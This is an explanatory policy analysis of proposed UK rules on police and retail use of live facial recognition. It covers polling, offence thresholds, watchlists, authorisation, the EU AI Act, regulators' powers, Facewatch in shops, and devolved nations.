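People can see a benefit without thinking it outweighs the drawbacks, which explains the gap between 91% and 64%. The Ipsos and Opinium results are also compatible. If 64% of people support the vans and 60% fear being wrongly implicated, at least 24% must do both. A campaign group and a minister could still give opposite impressions of public opinion by each accurately quoting a different poll.

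In *‘Proper oversight’ needed for police using facial recognition technology*, Jaffer reported polling in which most Londoners supported the technology, but two-thirds worried that errors could get people into trouble unfairly and 72% wanted the public to have a say in how the police use it.

Research for the ICO, the data protection regulator, found that 78% of respondents were comfortable with using facial recognition to find missing people and 77% with using it to identify suspects after an incident. Worries about civil liberties, privacy and police relying too heavily on the technology were the strongest predictors of discomfort. People who thought the technology was accurate, or who had a good opinion of the police, were more comfortable with it.

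### When people have time to discuss it

A fifteen-minute questionnaire can't show how people weigh these things against each other. The Home Office therefore also held a public dialogue with under-represented groups and published the findings in 2026 as *Police use of facial recognition technology: a public dialogue*. It planned the dialogue to reach people who might not answer an ordinary consultation, including those protected by equality law on grounds such as race, age or disability. Their views matter here because the survey found more opposition among young people and some minorities. A dialogue can help explain why people hold a view and what might change it, but it can't be used to estimate how many people share it.

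Independent discussions with different people in London the same year show that kind of reasoning in detail. *Focus groups on policing and technology* (2026) describes three groups, with 36 participants in total, held in June by the Police Foundation, a policing think tank. Most participants thought the Met was overstretched and poor at dealing with everyday crime such as phone theft, and most wanted it to use more technology. They were relaxed about CCTV, number plate cameras and drones, but LFR caused the most argument.

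Some participants said that people with nothing to hide had nothing to fear. Others saw their face as part of their identity and worried about what a future government might do with the data. Most leaned towards accepting LFR on conditions, but their support narrowed when they discussed particular public places, indefinite storage of data or new uses. One participant saw a need for it but said that "having a blanket use of it everywhere in the city isn't right".

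Participants agreed most strongly that a human should remain responsible for decisions. They also wanted signs, independent oversight and regular reports with local results. One group did not trust statistics alone and asked for real cases in which the cameras had found someone. The police already publicise such cases, but they choose the best ones.

### Is reassurance enough?

The police could ease some of the public's concern by explaining the system better, with clearer signs and plainer language. One of the Police Foundation's groups did not fully understand that the system discards the scans of people who don't match, or that it searches only a watchlist, not driving licence photographs or social media.

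Many people seem to want the police to use LFR less on residential streets and in low-crime areas. That calls for a rule about location, because explanation won't settle whether the cameras belong there. Jones has promised limits as well as reassurance, and the evidence supports setting limits.

The evidence is weakest on the fixed cameras the Met is now installing. The Home Office's survey described a van, and respondents answered it nine months before the Croydon pilot began. Someone who accepts an occasional van on the high street may feel differently about cameras that can scan them every day on the way to work. The Home Office could find out by repeating the survey with a description of fixed cameras, ideally before MPs vote on the bill.

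## Who should authorise its use, against whom, and who should check?

At present a police superintendent can approve an LFR deployment by their own force, and nobody outside the police has to agree. In November 2026 the government promised limits and a watchdog, but did not say how serious an offence must be or who would approve a deployment.

The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, Professor William Webster, wants police to use the technology only for very serious offences. Liberty wants a ban, with narrow exceptions that an independent body would have to approve. The ICO, the data protection regulator, mainly wants the rules to be specific. In June 2026 digital rights groups sent the Home Office a joint letter on the "minimum, necessary" human rights protections. Computer Weekly reported the letter under a headline saying that police use "must be strictly limited".

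### How serious should the offence be?

In its consultation paper, the Home Office asked whether the seriousness of the harm should affect when police can use facial recognition, and what should count as serious. It suggested considering the type and number of offences, the victim's characteristics, and any imminent threat to life. It also described an existing list of "qualifying offences", which affects how long police can keep someone's DNA and fingerprints. The list covers sexual, violent, terrorism and burglary offences, but not ordinary theft.

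In *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation*, Webster (2026) wrote that police should use intrusive technologies only for "very serious offences and not minor infringements". He wants Parliament to define seriousness in the Act. Liberty wants the legislation to contain a short list of permitted purposes. The police and industry figures whom the Home Office quoted in November asked for clear and consistent rules, but proposed no threshold. The government has said only that use must be proportionate, and Sarah Jones gave a parking fine as an example of a case where it would not be.

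A threshold based on the maximum sentence would be simple but would exclude little. Theft carries up to seven years, so even a five-year threshold would let the police look for shoplifters. A list of offences would work better, and Parliament has already written one for DNA.

Either kind of threshold needs a rule for people wanted by the courts, who made up more than half of the Met's LFR arrests in the year to September 2025. Some of them may have missed a hearing about a minor charge. The threshold would change little if every court warrant counted as serious, but the police would make fewer arrests if it applied to the original charge. The published figures don't show how many fewer.

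In its *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework*, the ICO agreed that seriousness should matter and said the likelihood of harm should too. It added that the sum of many minor harms across a population should not justify intrusive use that seriously harms a few people. The Court of Appeal reasoned similarly in the Bridges case, when it declined to treat many negligible intrusions as one large one. If both are right, neither supporters nor critics of LFR can make their case by adding up thousands of small harms, whether petty thefts or brief scans.

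Webster called a limit to very serious offences "essential if public support is to be maintained", but the surveys don't really support that. In the Home Office survey, 76% accepted LFR for burglary, theft and robbery, and 56% accepted it for antisocial behaviour. The ICO found that 83% were comfortable with police using facial recognition to find terrorism suspects, and 78% with its use in theft or burglary cases. But both surveys grouped theft with burglary, so they don't show what people think about scanning a street for shoplifters. The better argument for a high threshold is that scanning thousands of innocent people needs a strong reason, whether or not most of them mind.

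### Who should be on the watchlist?

The Home Office wanted the law to limit officers' discretion over "who can be on a watchlist". The consultation had no separate question on this, although it listed the size and nature of a watchlist among the things that affect privacy. In November the department referred only to "wanted people", which leaves out several groups the police look for now.

Webster would put the rules on watchlists in a mandatory code. His inspectors would visit forces to check that an appropriate officer had authorised the images on a list and that the force had deleted them on time. He also wants a clear legal basis for keeping custody photographs, because the police use them to fill watchlists. Without that basis, a force could follow all the watchlist rules and still use photographs it should have deleted years ago.

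The Home Office already applies a strict test when police ask its staff to search passport and immigration photographs for a face. The search must concern serious crime, national security or the protection of life, and staff must be satisfied that the police have exhausted all reasonable, less intrusive alternatives. Identifying one person is different from scanning a crowd, but the policy shows that the department can work with a short list of purposes.

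The code could require a force to record why each person is on its watchlist, whatever categories of people the Act allows. Such a record would have helped in 2025, when the police could not explain why each child on a watchlist had been included.

### How close a link to the place?

The government's test is that officers believe wanted people "could be present in an area". There are at least three ways to apply it.

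The strictest rule on whom the police may look for in an area would require evidence about each person, such as a tip-off. A middle option would require some local connection, such as a home address or an offence nearby. The loosest would require only evidence about the area, such as a high crime rate, and would let the police look there for people from anywhere. The Met's policy combines the last two by requiring some link to the hotspot only for suspects in lesser crimes.

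The Croydon pilot gives a rough idea of how many arrests a local test would prevent. According to the Met, 61% of the offences linked to the arrests took place in Croydon, so a rule requiring a local offence might have prevented up to about two-fifths of the arrests. It would have prevented fewer if a home address or a known meeting place also counted.

A local test would also shorten the watchlist. If only 3,000 of the 15,000 people on it had a connection to the area, the expected number of false alerts would fall by roughly four-fifths. The police currently have little reason to check each name, and they would have to decide whether fewer false alerts justified the extra work.

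The ICO would expect any permitted use to pass the existing data protection tests, including whether the technology is effective and whether a less intrusive method could achieve the same result. If the police know where someone lives, for example, they may be able to visit that person instead.

### Who should approve a deployment?

Under the College of Policing's guidance, an officer of at least the rank of superintendent must authorise a deployment in writing. In an emergency, a force can let an inspector authorise it, but a superintendent must be told as soon as practicable and decide whether the deployment should continue.

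The Home Office consultation described three levels of approval. Trained staff could use some technologies without further permission, a senior officer would approve others, and an independent body might have to approve the rest. The government said that some uses needed more senior authorisation and that the law should require it, but did not specify which uses.

Liberty wants an independent body to assess police requests to use LFR. The ICO agreed that riskier uses need stronger safeguards, but left it to people who know how police accountability works to decide who should approve them. It also asked the government to distinguish between approving a new technology and approving a single operation that uses an existing one.

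That distinction helps to explain Webster's position, which sounds closer to Liberty's than it is. He wrote that high-risk activities "should require pre-authorisation by an independent regulator", but he does not seem to want the regulator to approve every van deployment. He said it should judge types of technology, not individual systems, and that codes should set out the exceptional cases in which a force needs the regulator's agreement.

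Approving every van deployment would be feasible. If 60 vans each went out 100 times a year, police would make 6,000 applications. At two hours each, these would take about 12,000 hours, or the work of seven or eight full-time staff. An independent office already decides most police requests for phone and internet records, so there is a precedent. Judges could also decide the applications, but these fairly repetitive decisions would take up a lot of court time.

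The harder problem is whether the approver would ever refuse an application. An independent official would normally hear only from the police and could easily start approving standard applications without much thought. A superintendent knows the area better but belongs to the force that wants to use the cameras, and may be under pressure to produce arrests.

Parliament could combine the two by letting a superintendent authorise a single deployment against named suspects in serious crimes, while an independent body approves any fixed cameras and any deployment near protests, hospitals or schools. Fixed cameras need independent approval more than vans do, because a force could otherwise approve hundreds of similar sessions one at a time without anybody considering the total. Approval for fixed cameras could expire after a few months, so that the force would have to show what the cameras had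 achieved before it could keep using them.

### How does the European Union do it?

Liberty took its model from the European Union's AI Act. Article 5 has applied since February 2025 and, as Muncaster (2026), in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*, noted, largely prohibits police from using LFR in public spaces. It allows exceptions only where use is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

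- finding missing people and specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding suspects or offenders in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

The listed crimes include murder, rape, kidnapping, grievous bodily injury, drug trafficking and armed robbery, but not ordinary theft or burglary. A country that wants to use the exceptions must first pass its own law, which can be stricter than the Act.

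Police must then get approval for each use from a judge or an independent authority whose decision is binding. The approver must limit the time, area and people concerned to what is strictly necessary. In an urgent case, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results. They must also notify the national data protection and market surveillance authorities of each use.

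This is much stricter than the system in England and Wales. Police may use the technology only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically targeting, which is hard to reconcile with a standard list of 15,000 names.

Some critics of the police do not want the UK to copy the EU's AI Act. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* calls the Act's safeguards vague at best and, at worst, "circumventable in a myriad of situations". One possible gap is that Article 5 covers only "real-time" identification. The rules for searching recorded footage are looser, so a police force that can't scan a crowd live may still be able to search the video afterwards. "Missing persons" is also a broad category, and the Act does not require the person to be in danger.

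The Act could also be too strict in some cases. In January 2025, police found a registered sex offender with a six-year-old girl. Under the EU rules, the offender could not have been on the watchlist unless police already had evidence of a specific threat, because breaching a court order is not a listed crime. A British version could add offences like this one, but that would make the list longer.

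### One van in a shopping street

Suppose a police force wants to put a live facial recognition van in a shopping street on a Saturday because theft is common there. The table shows how four sets of rules might apply to five invented people. The Met column assumes that the street is a crime hotspot and that the authorising officer has specified theft as the crime problem there.

| Person sought | Met policy | Home Office's "wanted people" test | Webster's proposal | EU AI Act |
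|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man suspected of rape | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with prior approval |
| Woman suspected of stealing from shops in the street | Yes | Probably | Probably not | No |
| Man who missed a court hearing about a broken window | Yes | Probably | Probably not | No |
| Registered sex offender obeying his conditions | Yes | No, if read literally | Unclear | No |
| Missing girl of 14 | Only under a separate purpose | No, if read literally | Probably, as safeguarding | Yes, with prior approval |

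Liberty's model would probably give results close to the last column. The stricter rules would exclude the suspected shoplifter, although theft is the reason for sending the van. Local shopkeepers would find that hard to accept, especially if she had stolen from them 40 times. The consultation suggests taking the number of offences into account, which could bring a prolific thief within the rules while leaving out someone suspected of a single theft.

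The result also depends on whether the threshold applies to the deployment or to each person on the watchlist. If one rape suspect is enough to justify sending the van, the police could easily add the woman, the man with the broken window and thousands of others wanted for much less serious offences. A law meant to keep minor offenders off watchlists therefore has to apply its threshold to every name.

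Even the strictest rules would mainly reduce how many Saturdays the van could come, and would not change how many people it scanned on a given day.

### What should the police publish?

Liberty wants forces to announce deployments 14 days in advance, except in urgent cases. Forces would post a physical notice at the site and add an entry to a central register of all police use of facial recognition.

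Evidence from Croydon suggests that two weeks' notice would do less to warn off wanted people than police might fear. The pilot there had months of publicity, yet later deployments led to at least as many arrests each time. Notice would be more of a problem where police had specific intelligence about one suspect, who might hear of the deployment and stay away. An exception for such cases would deal with that.

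A central register would also make it easier to compare forces. The Met and Greater Manchester Police already publish logs, so other forces could presumably do the same. The most useful additions would be the categories of people on each watchlist, the offences behind the arrests and the number of applications officers refused. Without the number of refusals, nobody outside the police can tell whether approval is just a formality.

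Webster wants the regulator to summarise its audits for ministers and Parliament every year, and to make sure independent evaluations are public before police deploy a technology. He also proposes an anonymous line for experts, and possibly the public, to report concerns.

### What can the regulators do now?

The ICO already has stronger powers than those the government described in November for the new watchdog. If it has concerns about a plan, it can issue a warning. Once a force starts processing data, the ICO can reprimand it, fine it or serve an enforcement notice ordering it to stop. The ICO does not need a judge's approval first, although a force can appeal.

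| Body | How it can check | What it can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|
| ICO, now | Audits and complaints | Warn, reprimand, fine or order a force to stop |
| Commissioner, now | Site visits | Encourage compliance and report publicly |
| Forensic Science Regulator, now | Investigations | Issue a compliance notice if there is a substantial risk to the criminal justice system |
| New watchdog, as announced | Monitoring of compliance | In extreme cases, seek action that could lead to an injunction |
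| New watchdog, as Webster proposes | Audits and inspections, including of watchlists | Issue a compliance notice, order a force to stop, seek an injunction or prosecute |

The Commissioner's powers are the weakest. In an answer republished by the website Parallel Parliament, the government said forces using LFR "must also comply" with the Surveillance Camera Code of Practice, but the Commissioner can't make them.

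The office has also been empty at times. Biometric Update reported that the biometrics post had been vacant for almost a year before Webster started in November 2025. By law, only the Commissioner can decide certain police applications to keep people's biometrics, so a backlog built up. Webster wants the new law to let deputies act, so that a single vacancy can't stop the work again.

### What did the ICO's audits find?

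In August 2026 the ICO published lessons from its audits of five forces that use facial recognition. According to Muncaster, the ICO found some good practice but inconsistent compliance with data protection law, and said "significant improvements are still needed". Forces complied better when using LFR than when searching stored images.

The ICO told forces to improve senior oversight and staff training. It also wanted clear records of what personal information they used, where it came from and whom they shared it with. For searches of stored images, forces had to make sure that the images came from appropriate sources and were not kept too long. They also had to check that their systems were accurate and take steps to reduce bias.

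These are basic requirements, and some must be met before anyone can check the rest. If a force has no record of where a photograph came from, an inspector can't tell whether the force should have used it. The findings also suggest that the problem is partly poor compliance with existing law. Data protection law already required the police to do most of these things, and at least some of the five forces were not doing them properly.

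The ICO said that forces were willing to make changes, and it urged others to learn from the audits. Recommendations may well be the quickest way to improve a cooperative force. But even a regulator with strong powers has to know about a problem in time, and the ICO learned late of the bias in the national database. The consultation suggested giving the watchdog a power to request information, which is useful only if it knows what to ask for. A duty on police and the Home Office to promptly report test results that reveal bias would help at least as much as a new penalty.

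### Would an injunction deter anyone?

Chief constables would want to avoid a court order banning their force from using LFR, because it would be embarrassing and disruptive. But such an order mainly prevents future use. A force that had used an unlawful watchlist for a year would face no penalty for that year if it corrected the list before the hearing.

Injunctions also suit lasting problems better than brief ones. If an inspector found 300 people on a Met watchlist who should not have been there, the force would delete the list long before a judge could consider it. To get an injunction, the watchdog would have to show that the force was likely to repeat the mistake. With a compliance notice, it could simply order the force to change how it compiled its lists.

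In its consultation, the Home Office listed compliance notices and public declarations of non-compliance among the new body's possible powers. In its response, it said the body would "consolidate and expand" the functions of existing oversight roles. If those functions include the Forensic Science Regulator's, as the consultation proposed, the body should inherit a power to issue compliance notices in forensic work. It would be odd if it could not also issue them over LFR. The injunction may therefore be the last of several steps.

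Webster would go further and make it an offence to use the technology outside the rules, as the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 does for some kinds of surveillance. The offence would deter deliberate abuse, but prosecutors would probably use it rarely. Most of the failures the ICO found in its audits seem more like poor administration than crime, and frequent inspections with quick, binding orders would deal with them better.

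The watchdog will also need clear rules to enforce. The ICO pointed out that codes of practice are not usually directly enforceable, because regulators act on breaches of the underlying law. If the Act requires only that use be proportionate, a watchdog that finds a breach of the code may still have to prove that the deployment was disproportionate. Webster proposes making the codes mandatory. The ICO would prefer to put the detail in the legislation, which every regulator could then apply.

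They also disagree about who should write the codes. Webster wants the regulator to be responsible for them, while the ICO wants ministers to write them and Parliament to approve them, so that elected politicians settle any conflict between duties. The government's plan to write the police code in consultation with the regulator is closer to the ICO's view. In *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, Gikay (2026) proposed putting general rules and key safeguards in the Act and the details for specific uses in secondary legislation. That would work for LFR if the limits on watchlists and places counted as key safeguards. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, wants the framework to define the technologies it covers by their purpose and function, so Parliament would not need to pass a new Act for each one.

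A new regulator could create confusion of its own, because it and the ICO could reach opposite conclusions about the same deployment. The ICO rejected the idea that one body could do all the regulating, because data protection law will still apply to every scan. It suggested formal agreements between the two regulators and a legal duty to consult the ICO. It also warned that if the government reduced the ICO's role in policing, the EU might decide that British data protection was no longer adequate, which would make it harder for British and European police to share data.

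### What the Commissioner still wants to know

On 17 November 2026 the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner said he was very supportive of the government's direction but that its response lacked detail. He asked:

- which oversight mechanisms would be in the Act, and which in the code
- what the measures of necessity and proportionality would look like
- who would decide whether each use of a technology works and is acceptable
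- what meaningful oversight would involve in practice
- how national technical and operational standards would emerge
- how anyone would enforce the rules for businesses
- whether the new body would have enough resources

The question about necessity and proportionality matters most to someone walking past a camera, because the answer will determine how often police can use LFR and whom they can look for. Forces already have to meet both tests, but they apply them differently. The Commissioner said he had seen differences at recent deployments. In the ICO's research, 91% of people thought all UK forces should follow the same rules on facial recognition, but only 42% thought they did.

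Rules on who may authorise live facial recognition, and against whom, could make little difference if the new oversight body lacks resources. It would take over the work of two existing regulators and might also have to inspect watchlists, commission scientific tests and oversee technologies that police have not yet bought. If it could visit each force only once every few years, most deployments would depend on the judgment of the superintendent who approved them, much as they do now.

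## Which organisations, technologies and parts of the UK would the rules cover?

The new framework would apply to police forces and some other public bodies in England and Wales, but not to Police Scotland or the Police Service of Northern Ireland. Shops would get a separate code. The framework would cover live cameras, searches of stored images and checks officers make on their phones. Ministers have been less clear about whether it would cover software that infers emotions or recognises objects.

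### Public bodies besides the police

JUSTICE wanted the framework to cover every public body that enforces the law, including councils, HM Revenue and Customs, and the Department for Work and Pensions, which investigates benefit fraud. In November the Home Office promised rules for "law enforcement and other public bodies". The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner was pleased that the rules would "extend across public services".

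The rules would cover only law enforcement and what EconoTimes called "certain safeguarding work". A council using facial recognition to find a fly-tipper would probably be covered. A hospital using it to search for a patient with dementia might count as safeguarding. A school using it to take lunch payments would probably not be covered, since that is neither law enforcement nor safeguarding.

It is less clear whether the rules would cover Immigration Enforcement, the part of the Home Office that finds and removes people with no right to be in the UK. It has already set its own rules for LFR, covering watchlists, cooperation with the police and accuracy thresholds, according to *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* (McConvey, 2026). Entering the country illegally is a crime, but officials can also remove people by administrative decision, without prosecuting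 them. If the bill defined law enforcement as criminal investigation, some of this work could fall outside the new limits. The Home Office is drafting the bill, so it will in effect decide how far to restrict its own use of LFR.

### How shops build their watchlists

The British company Facewatch supplies live facial recognition to shops. Sainsbury's plans to extend it from 55 stores to more than 200 by Christmas 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), an unsigned blog post. If 200 stores open for 15 hours a day, their cameras will run for a combined 3,000 hours a day, whereas the police cameras in Croydon ran for about 100 hours in six months.

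Much of what is publicly known about Facewatch's methods comes from a complaint that lawyers wrote for Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch in 2022, so some details may have changed. Shop staff upload a photograph, the date, a short account of what happened and the person's name, if they know it. Facewatch adds the person to a national database and uses an algorithm to estimate where they are most likely to offend. It then puts them on the watchlists of shops in that area. The complaint gave that area a radius of eight miles in London and 46 miles in very rural areas. A circle with an eight-mile radius covers about 200 square miles, a third of Greater London, so one shop's accusation can put somebody on watchlists across much of the city.

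Staff need a reasonable suspicion to report someone, but not a police report or a conviction. Their reports could cover incidents up to two years old, in categories that included verbal abuse, which is not always unlawful. Nobody tells the person reported, who may find out only when a shop asks them to leave.

In April 2025, staff at a B&M store in Cardiff told Byron Long, 66, that he was barred for stealing £75 of goods. CCTV showed that he had paid for a £7 packet of cat treats on the visit in question. At a Sainsbury's in south London, staff mistakenly threw out Warren Rajah after the facial recognition system raised an alert about somebody else. He had to send Facewatch his passport and a photograph to prove he was not on its list.

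The software did not mistake one face for another in either case. Facewatch advertises 99.98% accuracy, based on its own checks of its matches, but even perfect matching would not have helped Mr Long, because the accusation was false. Testing for bias, one of the main safeguards ministers have promised for police systems, would not have helped him either. A code for shops would do more good by requiring evidence before staff put someone on a list and giving people a quick way to challenge their inclusion.

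Shops have a serious problem with theft, and SmarterArticles reports that Sainsbury's claims a 46% fall in logged incidents. That figure has the same weakness as the crime figures from Croydon unless Sainsbury's compared its stores with similar ones that had no cameras. The figure also depends on how consistently staff log incidents.

Tesco will use retrospective rather than live facial recognition in over 3,000 stores, according to Big Brother Watch's *Tesco to use non-live facial recognition in over 3,000 shops* (2026). A code that dealt only with live cameras would not cover this system, one of the largest private ones in the country.

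### Should shops follow the same rules as the police?

Data protection law covers face templates made by shops as well as those made by the police, but on different terms.

| | Police using LFR | Shops using Facewatch |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the faces | Police, mostly from custody photographs | Mainly shop staff, though some police forces can add images |
| Legal ground for using biometric data | Strictly necessary for law enforcement | Substantial public interest in preventing or detecting unlawful acts |
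| Human Rights Act | Applies directly | Does not apply directly |
| Equality law | Ban on discrimination, plus the public sector equality duty | Ban on discrimination |
| How long a face stays on the list | The Met deletes each watchlist within 24 hours | One year from the last offence for repeat offenders, the company said in 2022 |

The difference in the last row is smaller than it looks, because the Met can put the same person on its next watchlist. The legal ground matters more, because "unlawful acts" include civil wrongs as well as crimes. Page noted in *Two Cameras, Two Rules* that some retailers had reported using the technology on "troublemakers".

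If live facial recognition flags a shopper by mistake, the remedy depends on whether the police or the shop ran the camera. Page thinks the law should instead depend on where the camera is, and should limit all live facial recognition in public places to law enforcement purposes. Shops could still look for thieves, but not for people who had only broken the shop's rules.

He accepts that this would change little for most retailers, which already use the technology against crime. It would not have helped Mr Long, whom the shop accused of theft. A single standard would need to cover the evidence for putting someone on a list as well as the list's purpose. JUSTICE wants the framework itself to cover private operators who use the technology for law enforcement in places such as shops, parks and leisure centres.

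The Home Office chose a separate code for businesses, promising "consistency" between them and the police while recognising their "distinct legal and operational contexts". A reasonable argument for this is that the framework will give public bodies explicit powers that few people would want supermarkets to have. But a separate code could still give shoppers equally strong protection.

The code will also need someone to enforce it. The ICO is the obvious choice because it already regulates how shops use personal data, but its record with Facewatch is not encouraging. In February 2022 it told Facewatch that the company had breached data protection law in eight respects, including children's rights and how long it kept data. According to SmarterArticles, the ICO took no enforcement action. Facewatch did change some of its practices, and said that year that it had cut the time it kept repeat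 offenders' images from two years to one.

### When a shop's cameras alert the police

*Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Facewatch was preparing to alert the police in about four seconds when a shopper among the most serious entries on its watchlists entered a store. On 23 October the company began testing a related product, Facewatch Live, which compiles incident reports, CCTV and witness statements into case files for the police. It would not say which forces were accepting the files.

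Campaigners objected to both the new platform and Facewatch's software. Woodhams (2026), in *‘Cowboy policing’*, reported their warning that the platform was "ripe for wrongful privacy intrusion". Big Brother Watch's *Surveillance firm Facewatch can send your photo directly to police* (2026) complains that the software can send people's photographs to the police without their knowledge. In it, Carlo called Facewatch's business "a pre-crime mass surveillance system".

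The two products raise different problems. Shops have always given the police evidence of theft, and better case files could lead to more prosecutions. With instant alerts, the police would get the benefit of LFR without authorising a deployment or drawing up a watchlist. Officers could respond to an alert about someone their own policy would not have let them look for.

Police forces with formal agreements can also upload pictures to Facewatch's database, so they could have hundreds of shops looking for a person every day. Rules that applied only to cameras the police operate would not cover this.

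Parliament could close the gap by treating the police as users of a private system whenever they supply faces to it or have a standing arrangement to receive its alerts. The rule should not stop a shopkeeper from ringing 999 after recognising a violent thief. The Home Office wants businesses' use of the technology to complement police work, which suggests it expects more cooperation of this kind.

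### Software that reads emotions or recognises objects

The Home Office's consultation, *Legal framework for using facial recognition in law enforcement* (2025), asked whether the law should cover "biometric, inferential, and object recognition tools". Biometric tools recognise people by their face, voice, iris or walk. Inferential tools estimate what someone feels or intends, and object recognition tools find things such as bags and vehicles.

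In November the department promised a framework for "biometrics, facial recognition, and similar technologies". Voice and gait recognition are biometrics, so they should be covered. Inferential and object recognition tools would be covered only if they count as "similar technologies".

The case for including inferential tools is strong. Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) describes them as increasingly common and calls for the law to cover them. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Computer Weekly that companies were introducing "equally invasive biometrics" in public spaces to infer people's emotions and intentions. She thought a law focused only on policing would leave people unprotected.

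These tools are also harder to test than facial recognition. Researchers can check whether software has identified the right volunteer, but they can't easily check whether a frowning passer-by was angry. The promised tests for bias would mean little without known correct answers to compare the results with.

Object recognition is often less harmful than facial recognition, but it can also be used to track people. Someone searching for a red rucksack can follow the person wearing it from camera to camera without using their face. Police Scotland wants to try software called BriefCam on cameras around Marischal College in Aberdeen, where it would speed up searches of recorded footage by matching objects. BriefCam can also recognise faces, although the Scottish proposal excludes that feature. If a law covered only facial recognition, whether it applied to BriefCam could depend on a setting.

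Parliament will need a way to add future technologies to the law. The Commissioner calls this "essential", and expects facial recognition to spread to body-worn cameras and drones. One common method is to let ministers amend a list in the Act through regulations, subject to a vote in both Houses. JUSTICE prefers a definition by function, which would cover a new tool from the start if it identified, monitored or profiled people.

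The framework would create powers as well as obligations, so adding a technology to it could increase or limit that technology's use. If a minister added emotion recognition, for example, the police might gain clearer permission to use it. Parliament could avoid this by applying the safeguards to every new tool automatically and requiring a separate vote before anyone could use it.

### Passport and driving licence photographs

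A search of passport photographs, unlike a search of custody photographs, would include most of the adult population, even people who have never had anything to do with the police. Searching driving licence photographs would have a similar effect. People supply these pictures so they can travel or drive, not so the police can compare them with images from crime scenes.

The searches could still help identify an unclaimed body or a murder suspect with no criminal record. Passport photographs are clear and taken to a standard format, which makes matching easier.

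If the passport database held 50 million faces, it would be about three times the size of the Police National Database and would contain more lookalikes who could be wrongly matched. But groups that the police arrest more often would probably make up a smaller share of the wrong matches than they do in searches of custody photographs.

Home Office staff currently search passport photographs for the police only for a few serious purposes. The Home Office's *Options assessment* listed access to government image databases among the subjects on which the department wanted evidence. Gikay proposed several levels of approval that depend on the risk. Under such a system, identifying a dead body might need only a senior officer's permission, while searching for a suspect might need independent approval.

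The Home Office's November announcement did not mention these searches, and the introduction to its full response sets no rule for them. Until Parliament makes one, ministers can loosen the current policy without a vote. The Act could also ban the police from connecting live cameras to the whole passport database. Such a connection would let them identify almost everyone who walked past. Ministers have not announced any plan to do this, so a ban should require them to give up little.

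### Scotland

Policing is devolved in Scotland, and its single force, Police Scotland, has not yet used LFR. In September 2025, after a public "national conversation", the force signalled that it would keep working on the technology. Possible uses included policing nightlife and finding vulnerable or missing people.

Professor Webster, the commissioner for England and Wales, warned in November 2026 that this left Scotland in a "perilous position" (O'Sullivan, 2026, *Scotland in 'perilous position' over police use of facial recognition tech*). He pointed out that the EU already has legislation and England and Wales would soon have their own. Without an Act, Police Scotland would decide for itself what was necessary and proportionate. The Scottish Government calls this "an operational matter for Police Scotland", subject to data protection and human rights law and a statutory code.

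Scotland's own biometrics commissioner oversees the code, which dates from 2022. The commissioner's *Commissioner welcomes plan for strengthened legal framework around Live Facial Recognition* says Scotland already has "a comprehensive legal framework" for police images. The commissioner also supports the future use of LFR, mainly to protect women, girls and children from male violence. Webster thinks it is "still to be determined" whether the code would cover LFR, and calls the code "a poor substitute for primary legislation".

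Webster is right that a general code on police images is no replacement for specific limits on watchlists and locations. But "perilous" is a strong word for Scotland's position. Scottish police don't use LFR, so the Scottish Parliament still has time to legislate before they start. Police in England and Wales have used it for years without a specific Act. How far Scotland falls behind will also depend on the English and Welsh law. If that law requires only that LFR be proportionate, police in England and Wales will have nearly as much discretion as police in Scotland.

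Scotland's rules on cameras need attention in any case. Its national strategy for public CCTV dates from 2011 and has not kept up with AI, according to *Scotland’s biometrics commissioner calls for new public surveillance strategy* (Liang, 2026).

### Northern Ireland and the borders

Policing and justice are devolved in Northern Ireland as well, and the Police Service of Northern Ireland does not seem to have used LFR. If it did, the Human Rights Act and data protection law would apply, and the ICO could investigate. The Surveillance Camera Code of Practice would not apply, because it covers only England and Wales. Northern Ireland has its own equality duty, under the Northern Ireland Act 1998. A specific law on facial recognition would normally have to come from the Northern Ireland Assembly.

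Some organisations that use facial recognition work across these borders. British Transport Police also patrols Scotland's railways, so the new rules could cover its cameras at Carlisle station but not at Glasgow Central. Parliament makes immigration law for the whole UK, so it could apply the same limits to immigration officers everywhere. It could do the same for shops, since data protection law is also UK-wide. If the business code covered only England and Wales, a supermarket chain could run one watchlist system under two sets of rules.
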